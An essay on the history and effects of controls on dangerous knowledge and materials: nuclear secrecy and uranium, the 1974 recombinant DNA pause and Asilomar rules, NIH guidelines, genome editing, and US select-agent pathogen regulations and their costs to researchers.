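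The export controls kept strong encryption out of Microsoft's Windows for more than a decade, which presumably helped American intelligence. But they mostly affected people who bought ordinary products, since anyone determined to hide something could download a better program. They also harmed security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys of the export era and that attackers could force browsers to use them.

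### Textbooks and uranium

People who oppose restricting knowledge often cite nuclear weapons. *Propaganda or Science*, a post on the forum LessWrong that criticises proposals to ban openly released language models, argues that the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so a government can control the uranium instead of censoring every textbook on atomic physics. It adds that if an obstacle other than knowledge accounts for 99.9% of the difficulty of making a weapon, making the knowledge available increases the danger only slightly. The post concludes that anyone who wants to restrict information has to show that people cannot easily get it elsewhere and that lacking it is what stops them.

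The history of bomb design largely supports this. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts how nine University of Pennsylvania scientists who had worked on radar held a series of seminars in the autumn of 1945 to try to figure out the technical details of the bomb. In the 1960s a California weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to secrets to design one, and within about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Neither group could build a bomb, because they didn't have the fissile material.

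However, governments never left nuclear knowledge as open as the analogy suggests. Since 1946 American law has treated information on nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it. The more important gap in the argument is knowledge of how to make enriched uranium. Khan's customers bought drawings and parts for centrifuges, and Iraq's enrichment programme revived an American wartime method that the United States had declassified long before. Governments therefore have to guard the designs of enrichment plants as well as the uranium.

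Proposals to control synthetic DNA and AI chips are based on the same reasoning. It applies to them only if they meet four conditions for a control point.

Controlling an input works only if the dangerous technology can't be made without it. If states guarded enriched uranium but not plutonium, people who wanted to build a bomb would use plutonium instead.

The controlled item must also be hard to make and remain so. Enriching uranium was far harder with porous barriers than it is with centrifuges, and an encryption program costs nothing to copy once somebody has written it. Controls that rely on difficulty therefore have to change as engineering makes production easier.

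Someone must be able to detect production or diversion early enough for others to respond. The agency's detection goal for unused highly enriched uranium is one month, because a state could turn it into a bomb quickly. North Korea's neighbours had years to respond, so even early detection is of little use unless governments are willing and able to act on it.

Finally, legitimate users must be few, or able to switch to something safer. Most research reactors could switch to a safer fuel, but banks and online shops need strong encryption. American and British submarines, however, still run on weapons-grade uranium. Civilian demand for more enriched uranium may also rise again, because several companies are designing small power reactors for fuel enriched to just under 20%. R. Scott Kemp and four colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that a state could make a usable bomb from a few hundred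 kilograms of such fuel without enriching it further.

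## Recombinant DNA: the pause of 1974 and the safety rules that replaced it

In the early 1970s, some biologists began to worry about their own work. They used bacteria and enzymes that any good laboratory could keep in a refrigerator, so they had no material to guard comparable to enriched uranium. They relied first on persuasion, and in July 1974 they called for a pause, which lasted seven months. Safety rules then replaced the pause, and laboratories that alter genes still follow versions of those rules.

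Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. In a typical experiment, they use an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and can pass to one another, and then insert DNA from another organism. They put the ring back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA whenever it divides. A bacterium given the human insulin gene this way can produce insulin. Most researchers used *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with bacteria that cause disease. If a laboratory strain escaped with a dangerous gene, the gene might spread.

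### The experiment Berg gave up

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that one of Berg's students described the plan at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. The millions of people who had received SV40 in contaminated early polio vaccines seemed unharmed, but nobody knew what its DNA might do inside a gut bacterium, and Berg gave up the experiment.

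Berg's restraint did not stop others. By 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had a much simpler way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, and other laboratories were asking for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of these laboratories planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had abandoned.

Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July. In it, Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other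 would join the DNA of animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee asked only for care with experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria.

The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a group to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. Its members admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the deferral would delay worthwhile experiments.

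### Why researchers complied

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was universally observed. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim means only that no breach came to light. Still, many scientists protested against the letter but apparently complied.

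Researchers gave up little by observing the pause. It covered only two kinds of experiment, and they knew that scientists would soon meet to reconsider it. Few laboratories could do the work, and the people who had invented the method and held the plasmids had signed the letter. Most American molecular biologists and some leading European laboratories also depended on NIH grants, so defying the letter might have put their funding at risk. Berg had the Academy's support and could tell researchers when the matter would come up again, whereas Szilard had no institution behind him when he asked physicists in 1939 to stop publishing indefinitely.

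Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements that followed the pause were losing their influence over scientists. A pause of several years would probably have failed without official rules.

### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting was held from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 from the press. The organisers invited scientists who were doing or planning the work, along with experts who could help judge its risks. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day, and on the last day the participants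 debated it section by section and voted by show of hands. Lawyers had warned the participants the evening before that they might be liable for accidents, which by several accounts helped persuade the doubters.

Nearly all the participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

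| Risk | Typical experiments | Laboratory | Host bacteria and plasmids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Ordinary strains |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access; no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets | Existing strains, with safer ones as they become available |
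| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, safety cabinets and air pressure lower than outside | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce a severe danger to people or the environment | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested strains that can grow only in the laboratory |

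The field needed even the precautions that look elementary, because many molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous microbes. Fredrickson recalls that they worked with viruses on open benches and sucked up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged pipettes.

The last column of the table contains the meeting's most original idea, biological containment. Physical containment relies on sealed rooms and careful staff, whereas biological containment uses an organism weakened so that it dies if it gets out, even when somebody has been careless. At Asilomar, scientists held unscheduled workshops to design such bacteria, which they expected to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

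The participants still wanted to defer some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They expected to revise all the categories up or down as they learned more.

### The rules of 1976

The guidelines NIH issued on 23 June 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that each experiment received two grades, one for the laboratory, from P1 to P4, and one for the bacteria and plasmids, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which does not usually settle in the human gut. EK2 required a weakened system in which the foreign DNA survived outside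 special laboratory conditions in no more than one in 100 million cases. EK3 required further tests in animals.

Mixed fragments of bird DNA, for example, needed P3 and EK2. If a scientist first purified one harmless fragment to 99%, either grade could drop by one step. Mixed fragments from primates, including humans, needed P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval and very few P4 laboratories existed, so most researchers could not do this work. The guidelines also banned six classes of experiment, including any release of altered organisms into the environment.

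These requirements affected the race to make insulin. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. In 1978 a Harvard team tried to copy the human gene in a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, but because of contamination they got the rat gene again. Scientists working with Genentech, a new company in California, succeeded that year by assembling the human gene from chemicals, which required less containment.

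NIH could impose the guidelines only on research it funded, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily. Britain wrote its own rules at about the same time. They set minimum standards that officials could develop case by case and contained no outright prohibitions.

The American rules were hard to change. Fredrickson writes that they needed revision within six months, but NIH did not finish revising them until January 1979. The agency had included no procedure for amending them. It also had to prepare an environmental impact statement under a law that agencies normally applied to projects such as dams. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. Friends of the Earth sued to stop all of it, and there was a separate lawsuit to block an experiment designed to measure the risk. Fredrickson also regretted that the molecular biologists who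 wrote the rules had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic strain.

Once NIH began relaxing the rules, it moved quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) records that in January 1980 the agency lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, which scientists used in about 80% of studies. In April 1981 its advisory committee discussed making the whole code voluntary, as David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague had proposed. NIH exempted work with K-12 from the guidelines that July, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the remaining rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. The four grades of laboratory survive as biosafety levels 1 to 4, which now apply to work with natural pathogens as well as altered ones.

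### Misuse, the public and the Soviet Union

The organisers of Asilomar concentrated on accidents, although people already feared biological warfare and attempts to breed better humans too, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The programme had a session on ethics and law, but the final statement contains almost nothing on deliberate misuse. The National Institutes of Health did list "possible deliberate misuse" among the issues in its draft environmental statement of 1976, but containment measures such as sealed rooms and weakened bacteria offer little protection against a government that wants a weapon.

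The Soviet government had already decided to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful to the military than natural strains. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with influence over the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, promoted the idea. Several scientists told Zilinskas and a co-author that Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons and wanted power and money for Soviet biology, which lagged behind the West. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such work, but it went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

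Secret police officers told the programme's scientists that the United States was doing the same, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The convention provided no inspections that could have exposed either the programme or the false story. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons but decided against it because it thought the convention already covered such use.

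The Soviet Union decided on its programme before the 1974 pause, and Berg's committee was trying to prevent accidents, so it would be unfair to count the programme as a failure of the pause. The programme is stronger evidence against relying on scientists' agreements, or on a treaty without inspections, to stop a state. A much longer pause in the West might have slowed Soviet weapons scientists, who presumably learned from published methods, but it would also have delayed medicines and defences.

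The public's absence from Asilomar caused trouble sooner. Journalists could attend, but the organisers kept the tapes of the discussions for archival use and asked the Academy to forbid copies. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of residents to study them, who heard both sides for months and reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists. In early 1977 the council allowed the work under the NIH rules with some additions. Fredrickson had insisted on a public hearing before issuing the guidelines, which dismayed the committee that wrote them. At the end of 1978 the government added 14 members to that committee, six of whom were not biologists.

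A broader agenda at Asilomar might have prevented any agreement, because the scientists barely had time in four days to grade experiments by risk. But they were also deciding what risks other people should bear, and the later fight in Congress suggests that deciding this among themselves saved less time than they had hoped.

### Bad arguments on both sides

While the public dispute was still going on, the philosopher Stephen Stich rejected the claim that scientists have an unlimited right of inquiry, since such a right would permit giving plutonium to small children to see what happens (*The Recombinant DNA Debate*, 1978). He noted that the people who raised this argument were mostly opponents of the research, who wanted to refute it.

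Some opponents argued that nobody should do the research because a catastrophe was possible. Stich accepts that it was possible, but points out that the same reasoning would forbid nearly all research, since a new chemical could turn out to be an uncontrollable poison. It would also forbid giving up genetic engineering, because the world might later lack the altered crops it needed to avoid a famine.

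Others objected that the work moved genes across natural barriers between species. Stich doesn't think crossing these barriers is wrong in itself, because that view would condemn even a harmless bacterium that makes insulin. He takes more seriously the view that people should halt an activity unless they have good reason to think it very unlikely to cause a disaster, but he criticises this view for ignoring the activity's benefits.

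To estimate the likelihood of an epidemic, Stich divides it into steps. Someone must make a dangerous bacterium, which must then escape, survive outside the lab, and compete with microbes already adapted to that environment. Scientists can measure escape and survival fairly directly. Suppose that one experiment in 1,000 leads to an escape and that the weakened strain survives in one escape out of 10,000. The chance of an epidemic then can't exceed one in 10 million per experiment, even if the other steps are certain. A million such experiments would raise that limit to just under 10%, so the limit is reassuring only if the measured figures are very small or the other steps are also unlikely. It doesn't apply to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose a hardy strain and release it.

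In weighing harms against benefits, Stich agrees with the common view that, in many cases, the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. But he sees no clear way to apply that principle here, because whether an act causes harm depends on what counts as the normal course of events. If research is normal, banning it harms the patients it would have saved, but if the absence of research is normal, permitting it harms the people whom an accident would kill.

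Stich thinks it makes more sense to prevent the misuse of knowledge than to prevent the knowledge itself. The history of the DNA-cutting enzymes shows that nobody could have picked out the dangerous research in advance. He also finds it inconsistent to believe that institutions are too weak to stop monstrous applications but strong enough to enforce a ban on research. This is a good objection to a general ban, but it is weaker where stopping a few laboratories would be easier than policing everyone who could later use their results. Stich was also too confident that governments would refuse abhorrent uses, since the secret Soviet programme was already under way.

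### Safe rules or a small danger

Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the kinds of recombinant DNA experiment that worried Berg's committee. The rules might have prevented one, or the experiments might have posed little danger. The second explanation seems more likely for K-12. After 1981, with the rules relaxed, far more laboratories were doing the work with far fewer precautions, and no harm appeared. If strict containment had been preventing serious harm, some should have appeared then.

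Direct tests support this. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH ran the experiment that opponents had sued to stop, putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. They reported in 1979 that the virus was much less infectious in this form than on its own. So the hazard from ordinary work with weakened laboratory bacteria was small, and the strict rules of 1976 to 1979 prevented little. Watson came to regard the whole episode as a mistake.

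The same evidence is much less informative about the experiments that the scientists deferred in 1975, because NIH kept tighter controls on work with toxins and dangerous pathogens and nobody ran the corresponding test. The original pause was not unreasonable, given that it lasted seven months and the risks were unknown. The bigger setback for research was the 30 months in which NIH could not revise rules that its own director thought were out of date.

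### Asilomar in 2025

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers invited ethicists, security specialists and others as well as biologists, and put biological weapons and artificial intelligence on the agenda. Groups wrote short appeals, called entreaties, and individuals signed the ones they supported. The participants did not vote on a common set of rules. One of the clearest points of agreement was that nobody should create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses.

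The 1975 meeting produced instructions that a funder could enforce. The 2025 meeting covered the subjects the first had avoided, but it ended with recommendations to many bodies. By then biotechnology had become a worldwide industry, and no single funder could have imposed an agreement on it.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that a child's descendants can inherit the change. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

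In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none warned the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

The conditions that had helped Berg were missing. He Jiankui needed only a small team and cooperative doctors, he had his own money from business, and he hoped to become famous as the first to create a gene-edited baby. The norm set no date for a decision, and nobody could say when society would have reached broad agreement. Even so, the norm did not collapse after he broke it. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, a Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 did not carry them out, and by the end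 of 2025 no one else had announced such a birth.

In March 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on the clinical use of heritable genome editing. Governments would pledge not to permit any such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Many countries already prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos, and since late 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start them.

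Investors nonetheless backed embryo editing, and in 2025 several start-ups announced plans to develop it. One of them, Preventive, said it had raised about $30 million and would not attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed that editing was safe. Another, Bootstrap Bio, was considering Honduras for its first trials. A biologist who ignored Berg's letter in 1974 could have lost an NIH grant, but these companies do not depend on such grants and can look for a country that permits the work.

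## Pathogen laboratories after 2001: security rules and who can still do the research

The embryo-editing companies can avoid a funder's conditions by raising private money, but US federal law requires every laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus to register, whoever pays for the work. These rules have controlled access to dangerous pathogens for more than twenty years, so they provide some evidence on whether such controls make attacks less likely and whether they restrict science to an elite.

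### How the rules work

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. No law prevented him from owning them. According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015), Harris opened an account with a faked letterhead, and the supplier became suspicious only when he telephoned to complain about slow delivery. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

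In 1996 Congress told the government to list the most dangerous organisms and toxins, known as select agents, and control their transfer. A laboratory had to register only if it sent or received a listed organism. Stephen Morse of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) co-chaired the committee that designed the scheme, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete, because it left out any laboratory that had simply kept its old cultures.

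In October 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which barred certain people from possessing listed organisms. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 required any laboratory that possessed them to register. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly enforce these rules through the Federal Select Agent Program. At the end of 2024, the program's list had nearly 70 entries, including smallpox virus, the poison ricin and several pathogens of livestock and crops.

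To register, a laboratory must list the organisms, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before work can start and usually at least every three years afterwards, sometimes without warning. The laboratory needs approval to ship a culture, and often to change its research plans. In 2024 the programme approved 551 changes to existing plans and 126 new plans.

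The FBI checks each person's records every three years. The law bars people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country illegally and people a court has committed to a mental institution. It also bars most citizens of countries the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents.

In 2012 the government added stricter requirements for 13 organisms and toxins that could kill the most people or do the most economic damage. Laboratories must keep them behind three physical barriers, install intruder alarms and arrange for guards or police to arrive within 15 minutes. They must also assess whether each researcher is suitable and ask staff to report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues.

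The programme can suspend or revoke a registration. In 2019 the CDC halted work at the army's main biodefence institute, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, for several months because of faults in its waste-water treatment. Anyone who holds a dangerous organism without a peaceful reason can go to prison for up to ten years. In 2002 prosecutors used this provision against Tomas Foral, a University of Connecticut student who had kept some anthrax-infected animal tissue when his professor told him to clear out old specimens. His supervisors told investigators that students in his field routinely saved such material, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*.

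### What the rules bought

The background checks exclude few people directly. In 2024 they identified 18 people whom the law bars, while the programme granted 4,210 approvals and renewals. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions and three used illegal drugs. None of the recorded reasons was a link to terrorism. The checks may deter people who know they would fail, but nobody can count these people.

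The checks would probably not have stopped the 2001 anthrax attack that led to them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked at Fort Detrick for about thirty years, sent the anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted specialist who needed the bacteria for his job. The suitability assessments of 2012 are meant to identify such a person, but they rely on colleagues noticing that something is wrong.

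Morse notes that laboratories reported no thefts of listed organisms between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. They also reported no thefts in 2024. But these figures depend on inventories, which can miss a theft. Nuclear inspectors can check for missing uranium by weighing it, but because bacteria multiply, a thief could take a trace of a culture and grow more, leaving the number of vials unchanged.

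Many listed organisms also live in nature, and Morse accepts that people with some microbiological training could obtain them without access to a registered laboratory. The rules therefore protect best against organisms that no longer circulate, such as smallpox virus. They protect poorly against ricin because people can make it themselves from castor beans, as those who mailed it to President Obama in 2013 and President Trump in 2020 did.

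Attacks with stolen pathogens are so rare that even two decades without one would be weak evidence that the security rules work. Suppose that without the rules such an attack would happen once every 25 years on average. Even if the rules had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing no attacks in the 23 years from 2002 to 2024.

The clearest security benefit is to investigators. If somebody like Harris ordered plague bacteria today, possessing them would itself be a crime. After another attack, the FBI could find out at once which laboratories held the organism and who had access to it.

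The rules may also prevent accidents. In 2024 laboratories reported 273 releases, which include spills, needle pricks and bites from infected animals. Afterwards 945 people received medical attention, but nobody fell ill. Of those 945, 876 worked in unregistered laboratories, such as clinical ones where staff had not known what a patient's sample contained. This suggests that precautions work when people know what they are handling, but a safety rule could provide that benefit without background checks.

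### Papers per million dollars

The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that the rules might hinder research on vaccines and treatments, leaving society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. At least two prominent scientists announced that they would stop working on listed organisms.

Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues tested these fears in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after 2002, traced who had written them and with whom, and compared the output with federal research funding. They excluded review articles and other papers that the rules could not have affected. They used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia but is not on the list, as a comparison because any change affecting all microbiologists should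 have appeared there too.

The number of papers on the listed organisms rose after 2002, but funding rose much faster. Morse gives these figures from the study:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

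*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so only part of the increase is specific to the listed organisms. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of a paper rose 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

Factors other than the rules could also explain the rest. Federal spending on biodefence research rose from about $50 million in 2001 to more than $1 billion in 2003, and much of it went to buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers. Morse adds that the study didn't account for the rising cost of laboratory animals, or for universities that made researchers charge more of their salaries to grants. The legal requirements were also the same for anthrax and Ebola, so they alone cannot explain why the cost of anthrax papers rose so much more. The study shows that the research became more expensive, but not how much of the increase the rules caused.

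Its findings about who does the research contradict the worst predictions. After 2002, new scientists entered research on the listed organisms but not on *Klebsiella*. Many soon left, and Morse suggests some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. More institutions took part, military laboratories collaborated more, and no small group of gatekeepers came to control the research.

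American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola and fewer on anthrax. But the anthrax decline was in research that did not require live, dangerous bacteria, so restrictions on possessing them are unlikely to have caused it directly. Scientists the team interviewed said that collaboration had increased but become slower, because sending an organism to a partner or letting a visitor into the laboratory took so much paperwork.

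In these first years, the rules did not restrict the field to an elite. But the government was also spending heavily to bring people into it, and that spending could have hidden the effect of the rules.

### Who pays the fixed cost

Later figures are less encouraging. According to Morse, the Federal Select Agent Program had more than 400 registered facilities and over 13,000 approved people at the end of 2012. By the end of 2024 it had 230 facilities and 8,902 approved people. Universities made up 36% of the facilities, a share that had barely changed since 2015, so the decline was not concentrated in universities or in companies. It may have been concentrated in small laboratories, but the programme's figures do not include laboratory size.

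For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed researchers, safety officers, public health laboratories and companies about the burdens the rules had placed on them. The interviewees were not a representative sample, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often. Many laboratories let their registration lapse after the rules changed in 2005, and more did so after 2012. Checking one person for work with the most dangerous organisms could cost over $2,000, and maintaining security equipment cost about as much as buying and installing it.

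Institutions differed greatly in how they could respond to the security rules. Some universities rearranged their rooms so that fewer people needed clearance. Public health and veterinary laboratories often couldn't, because all their staff share the same space and test for many diseases. Their buildings are also old, and the veterinary ones average about 40 years. Small drug companies avoided the expense of complying by hiring registered contractors, who passed it on to the government through their fees.

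People at the start of their careers lost opportunities too. Several institutions ended or greatly reduced their programmes for visiting scientists, because a visitor usually has to join the host's security scheme even after passing the checks at home. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because clearance could take many months, while their salaries had to come from grants with deadlines. The 18 people whom the law barred in 2024 don't include these scientists, whom nobody had judged dangerous.

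Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on how much research a laboratory does, so it takes a larger share of a small laboratory's budget. In an invented example, barriers, alarms and a compliance officer cost every laboratory $200,000 a year, and each researcher's clearance costs $2,000. A laboratory with 60 researchers and a budget of $12 million pays $320,000, or 2.7% of its budget. A laboratory with four researchers and a budget of $800,000 pays $208,000, or 26%. If the government paid the fixed $200,000 for both, each would spend 1% of its budget on compliance.

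The rules have also accumulated. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how government agencies with maximum-containment laboratories added their own stricter requirements, and the 2026 US policy on virus experiments imposes further compliance duties.

### Stem cells, mice and satellite images

Economists have studied similar effects in other fields through natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions for some researchers but not others. Of three such events, one made research harder and two made it easier.

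In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, to cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells*, by Furman, Murray and Stern, points out that the policy also allowed the first federal funding of such work, although people often call it a ban. Scientists could still use newer cell lines with private or state money, but they had to keep that work separate from anything the federal government paid for. According to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego would therefore have needed to raise funds and set up another laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies, and he said he was limiting his effort in the field.

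Jeffrey Furman and his colleagues compared American stem-cell research with stem-cell research elsewhere and with work on RNA interference, another young field in biology. American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, according to a summary by ITIF (2012), a technology think tank. The gap later narrowed, but Furman and his colleagues found that work after 2003 came mainly from researchers at elite American institutions and those with foreign partners. Scientists at less prominent institutions, who were less likely to have rich donors or foreign collaborators, gained much less from the recovery.

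The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues the opposite, that the policy increased total funding by provoking states, companies and philanthropists to step in. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. But total funding can rise while fewer institutions do the research, since universities outside California could not apply for that money and donors tend to give to famous institutions.

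The mouse study is about the removal of restrictions. In the 1980s Harvard scientists engineered a mouse that readily develops cancer, and the chemical company DuPont acquired the rights to it. DuPont also controlled a technique for switching off genes in chosen mouse tissues. It restricted how scientists could share the animals and claimed a stake in commercial products from the research. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to let academic scientists use the mice and the technique on much easier terms.

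*Of Mice and Academics*, a 2016 paper by Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and three colleagues, tracked papers that built on the affected mice and compared them with papers on laboratory mice that the agreements did not cover. Research with the affected mice increased, and much of the increase came from scientists and institutions that had not worked with those mice before. The newcomers also took the research in more varied directions. The old terms had therefore held back new ideas as well as further work on existing ones.

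Satellite images provide better evidence about how access affects researchers in poorer countries. The American Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In the 1980s the government handed sales of the images to a private company, which charged up to about $4,400 per scene and restricted copying. The price later fell to about $600, and in 2008 the images became free. Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan studied about 24,000 publications that used the images. They reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020 that easier access increased the amount and quality of the research. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained disproportionately. Those who began using the images after access improved often studied neglected regions near their homes.

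All three studies support the worry that barriers favor researchers with money and connections. They are less useful for judging how strict pathogen rules should be, because cheap satellite images and cancer-prone mice did not give anyone a weapon. Making anthrax research as easy to enter would also bring in newcomers, but it would give more people access to the bacteria. The stem-cell policy is the closest parallel, since it left the research legal but added a large fixed cost. Unlike the early pathogen rules, it came without a surge of federal money to cover that cost.

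### Community laboratories and poorer countries

Community laboratories let people without a university post do biology, usually for a membership fee. Genspace in New York, one of the first, opened in 2010. Such laboratories normally work with harmless organisms and could not afford to register for dangerous ones, so the select agent rules barely affect them, but broader licensing would. Germany forbids genetic engineering outside approved facilities, so an amateur there has to find one that will let them in. This gives amateurs less freedom, but a shared laboratory can meet one set of requirements for all its members. It can also provide training and supervision that somebody working alone at home would lack.

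Researchers in low-income countries have more to lose, because they deal with many of the listed diseases in their daily work. Lassa fever kills people in West Africa every year, and anthrax still infects farmers and their animals in many poor regions. American law cannot stop a Nigerian hospital from studying Lassa virus, but it can make it harder for a Nigerian scientist to train in an American laboratory or exchange samples with one.

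During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, health workers sent thousands of patient samples to secure laboratories in richer countries. Scientists in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone then depended on foreign institutions to study the virus, more because their own countries lacked secure laboratories than because of any American rule. But a security standard that only rich countries can afford has the same effect, and it leaves fewer skilled people where the next outbreak is likely to begin.

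### Licences that don't close a field

Medicine and aviation suggest that licensing need not limit a field to a small elite. More than a million doctors practise in the United States, and about 800,000 people hold a pilot's certificate of some kind, including students. Applicants know what they have to learn and which tests to pass. Nuclear work can also be open to beginners. At Reed College in Oregon, undergraduates operate a research reactor after passing federal examinations.

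Germany has long restricted who can work with dangerous pathogens. A 1900 law required scientists to meet educational requirements and obtain a state licence. Morse notes that Germany, unlike the United States, did not pass new biosecurity laws after 2001, because it treated bioterrorism mainly as a public health problem.

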